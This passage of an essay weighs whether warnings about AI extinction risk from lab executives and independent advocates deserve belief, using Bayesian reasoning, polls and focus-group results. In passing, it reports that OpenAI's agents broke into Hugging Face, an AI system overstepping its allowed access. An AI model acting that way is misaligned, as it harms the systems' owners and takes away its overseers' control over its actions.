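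#### When warnings share a source

The figure of 29% holds only if the two speakers are independent. Suppose both are repeating the same alarming forecast, which had a 0.3 probability of appearing if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't. Hearing them both gives the listener no more evidence than reading the forecast herself, so her belief rises only to 25%. Ten independent outsiders, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise her belief from 10% to more than 99.9%, but ten who were all repeating the same forecast would raise it only to 25%.

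The strongest argument critics can draw from the ties between labs and advocates is that agreement among connected people is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Altman and Coxon both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and many advocates learned to worry from the same few writers. The 1,300 lab employees who signed the July letter provide more evidence than one employee, but much less than 1,300 people who had never spoken to each other, even if all the signatories are sincere. Someone who reached the fear by a different route therefore adds more evidence than another signatory from the same circle. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Lina Khan, whose job in 2023 was policing big companies as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe, like,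 15 percent".

#### Conviction as a bias

Long-held certainty can bring a ratio close to 1, as money can. An advocate who has been certain for 20 years will warn about the next model however it behaves in tests. If she would warn with probability 0.95 when the danger is real and 0.9 when it isn't, her latest warning moves the listener from 10% to about 10.5%, a smaller shift than the executive produced. This is true even if she is completely honest and unpaid. Her original change of mind was evidence because she could have reached the opposite conclusion, but repeating her conclusion every year adds little.

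The same applies to people who always offer reassurance about AI. In January 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed "doomers" for the public's dislike of AI, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. His company sells AI chips, so he would probably have said this whether or not the doomers had a point.

A committed speaker becomes informative when she says something her commitment doesn't predict. Soares gave a small example in Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which gave 89 people the same survey before and after a Harvard event about his book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. An advocate would hope to report that result, and people who attend such an event are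 hardly typical. But among the self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it, and Kestin and Soares put this in their abstract. There were probably few experts, so the result is weak, but Soares had no obvious motive for drawing attention to it.

METR's reasons to be tactful with Anthropic bias it towards silence, the opposite of the bias critics usually describe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and METR would warn with probability 0.2 if it were and 0.02 if it weren't. A warning would raise the listener's estimate to about 53%, while silence would lower it only to about 8%. So people who worry about METR's ties to Anthropic should worry most when it reports nothing alarming.

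### Which objections survive

The charge of regulatory capture is strongest when aimed at particular provisions in a law. Anthropic's leaked draft bill let labs hire evaluators without a licence and overrode state laws, and a critic can show what is wrong with those provisions without knowing whether Amodei is sincere. In 2023 Altman openly acknowledged the danger that new rules could leave only large companies like his in the market, as Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) recounted. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that when he addressed Congress that year, he listed privacy, disinformation and other harms without mentioning extinction. If they are right, he asked for licences without using the warning that critics say was meant to win them. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

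The hype charge also still applies to a company's claims about its own product. In spring 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model, which is unusually good at cybersecurity work, was too powerful for general release, and gave access only to selected partners. Altman dismissed this as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it too, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Altman was competing with Anthropic, so his accusation deserves less weight too. A restricted release is hard to assess because it may be the responsible choice, but it also keeps most outsiders from testing the claim that justified it.

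Critics still make this charge in its broad form, as Serazio (2026) did in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) was more precise about the audience, arguing that portraying AI as immensely powerful helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, but frightens consumers. Neither argument applies to an advocate who has no AI to sell.

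Donor influence is still a concern for METR, the Tarbell Center and other groups that take money from Anthropic's early investors. It makes their warnings less independent of one another, so the warnings together are weaker evidence.

Other objections fail once the groups are judged separately. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter on the website of Ng's education company, accuses "anti-AI propagandists" of giving a one-sided view to benefit their own organisations. Its example is big AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block open-source competitors. Like Andreessen's essay, the letter takes a charge that fits companies and applies it to campaigners as well.

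Popular appeal also doesn't explain why advocates talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and harm to children did best. An organisation that wanted only a large following would drop extinction and campaign about children. A few rich donors do care about extinction far more than the public does, and this could influence a nonprofit that depends on their grants, but it can't explain why volunteers with no grants keep using the message.

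| Objection | Against lab executives | Against independent advocates | What would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A provision protects established labs | Survives | Survives if they back the same provision, whatever their reasons | The text of the bill, and who qualifies for exemptions |
| Warnings exaggerate what a product can do | Survives | Only where they repeat a lab's untested claims | Tests by people outside the lab |
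| Donors shape what people say | Weak; their own shares matter much more | Survives for groups that investors in labs fund | Published amounts, and any case of a donor interfering |
| The speaker would warn whatever the evidence | Possible | Survives for the most committed | Whether the speaker has ever revised an estimate downwards |
| The labs invented the fear of extinction | Fails, because the fear is older than the labs | Fails for the same reason | Already settled by the dates |
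| Calls for a halt are a bid for protection | Fails, since the labs oppose a halt | Fails, since the activists own nothing it would protect | A lab that asked for a halt while narrowly ahead |
| AI is safe because the people warning about it profit | Fails as logic | Fails as logic, and they mostly don't profit | Research on AI itself |

### What the public makes of the warnings

No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether they think AI companies' warnings are sincere. The closest evidence comes from focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The research firm ran them in July and August 2026 to find persuasive arguments for safety rules.

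In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and warnings that had looked like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them. Engagious had changed other parts of the script too, and focus groups are small, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The result does match the Bayesian account's prediction, since an attack that has happened is evidence of danger regardless of anybody's honesty.

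People can believe a warning while distrusting the person who gives it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's statements about the dangers of AI resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. In an August 2023 poll from the AI Policy Institute, cited by the campaign group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The institute is an advocacy group, so the question's wording is worth checking. But The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a similar attitude in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026. Although 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, 73% worried that those companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Slowing down seemed good to 55% and bad to 13%.

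Many Americans have no opinion of the executives. In a January 2026 Morning Consult poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), 44% had no opinion of Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 26% a favourable one. Arguments about his motives can't do much to shape the opinions of people who don't know who he is.

Distrust of motives was not the main reason for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement either. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey in which 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Investors and columnists seem to give the hype and capture charges far more attention than the public does, though nobody has asked the public directly.

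### Coalitions, regulators and headlines

Confusing the two groups can weaken campaigns for AI rules. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by the executives but grudgingly accepted specific rules after hearing about present and future dangers. A campaign that relies on chief executives to make its case may therefore lose people who would have supported its policies. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree about very little, both compared the need for AI talks with China to Reagan's negotiations with Gorbachev, according to Interia, though Bannon wanted to begin by cutting off China's supply of chips. An alliance like theirs would be hard to hold together if its members thought they were helping Anthropic.

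The mistake also affects who people think should supervise AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Americans agree much less about who should regulate it. Just Capital (2026) found that 23% preferred a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18% a coalition of AI industry leaders and 13% an international board of experts, while 20% weren't sure. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the industry coalition.

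Treating company executives and independent safety advocates as one camp can lead to two opposite mistakes. People who distrust the camp will want to keep its evaluators and researchers out of a new agency, which would leave the agency short of the few people able to test a frontier model. People who trust the camp may think an industry coalition is enough, because those who worry about safety appear to be in it already.

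Press coverage makes the confusion worse. A Politico poll in mid-September found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The online summary of *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described most people as "buying" what AI leaders had told them, although respondents could have got the idea from Hinton, Coxon or films. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted to pace AI development and that the public was "also on board". It cited 48% support for a pause and 31% opposition as evidence, but Amodei had written days earlier that he was not asking for a halt.

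The wording matters because opinion changes with it. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in an Associated Press poll the next month. An executive who wants a 60-day wait and an activist who wants a treaty can each cite that majority, but it doesn't show support for either proposal.

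### Should advocates work with the labs?

Advocates disagree about how close they should get to the companies. The case for cooperation has changed little since Alexander made it in 2022, and SB 53 is now an example of a law that a friendly lab helped pass. Some people who work on AI policy add that regulation can go wrong for reasons other than lobbying, for example if a government takes control of AI development and is worse than the companies at making it safe.

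Some policy advocates complain that the AI safety community has treated everyone who fears extinction as a natural ally. In their experience, this discouraged people from saying publicly what they believed, talking to politicians, or working with groups that wanted the same laws for other reasons. They would instead choose allies based on policy. By that standard, Encode should work with Anthropic on a disclosure law and against it on a bill that overrides state laws, which is roughly what Encode has done.

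People also disagree about whether employees' good faith tells you anything about their company. Some trust particular researchers at the labs and think their presence makes the labs safer. Others reply that a company spending enormous sums to win a market is not behaving like an organisation whose main worry is human survival, whatever its staff believe. Both can be right, since a company's direction depends on investors, contracts and competitors as well as what its researchers want. The second point is more useful to an advocate deciding whether to rely on a lab's promise, because the researchers she trusts may not be the ones who decide whether to keep it.

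Cooperation also loses advocates some credibility, and more now than it used to. The lab chiefs' signatures won publicity for the extinction statement in 2023. Three years later the public had heard many executives warn about AI, and their names did not help with the conservatives in the focus groups. Backing a bill together is now better for advocates than signing a statement together, because anyone can read what the company has agreed to do and see whether it would have done it anyway.
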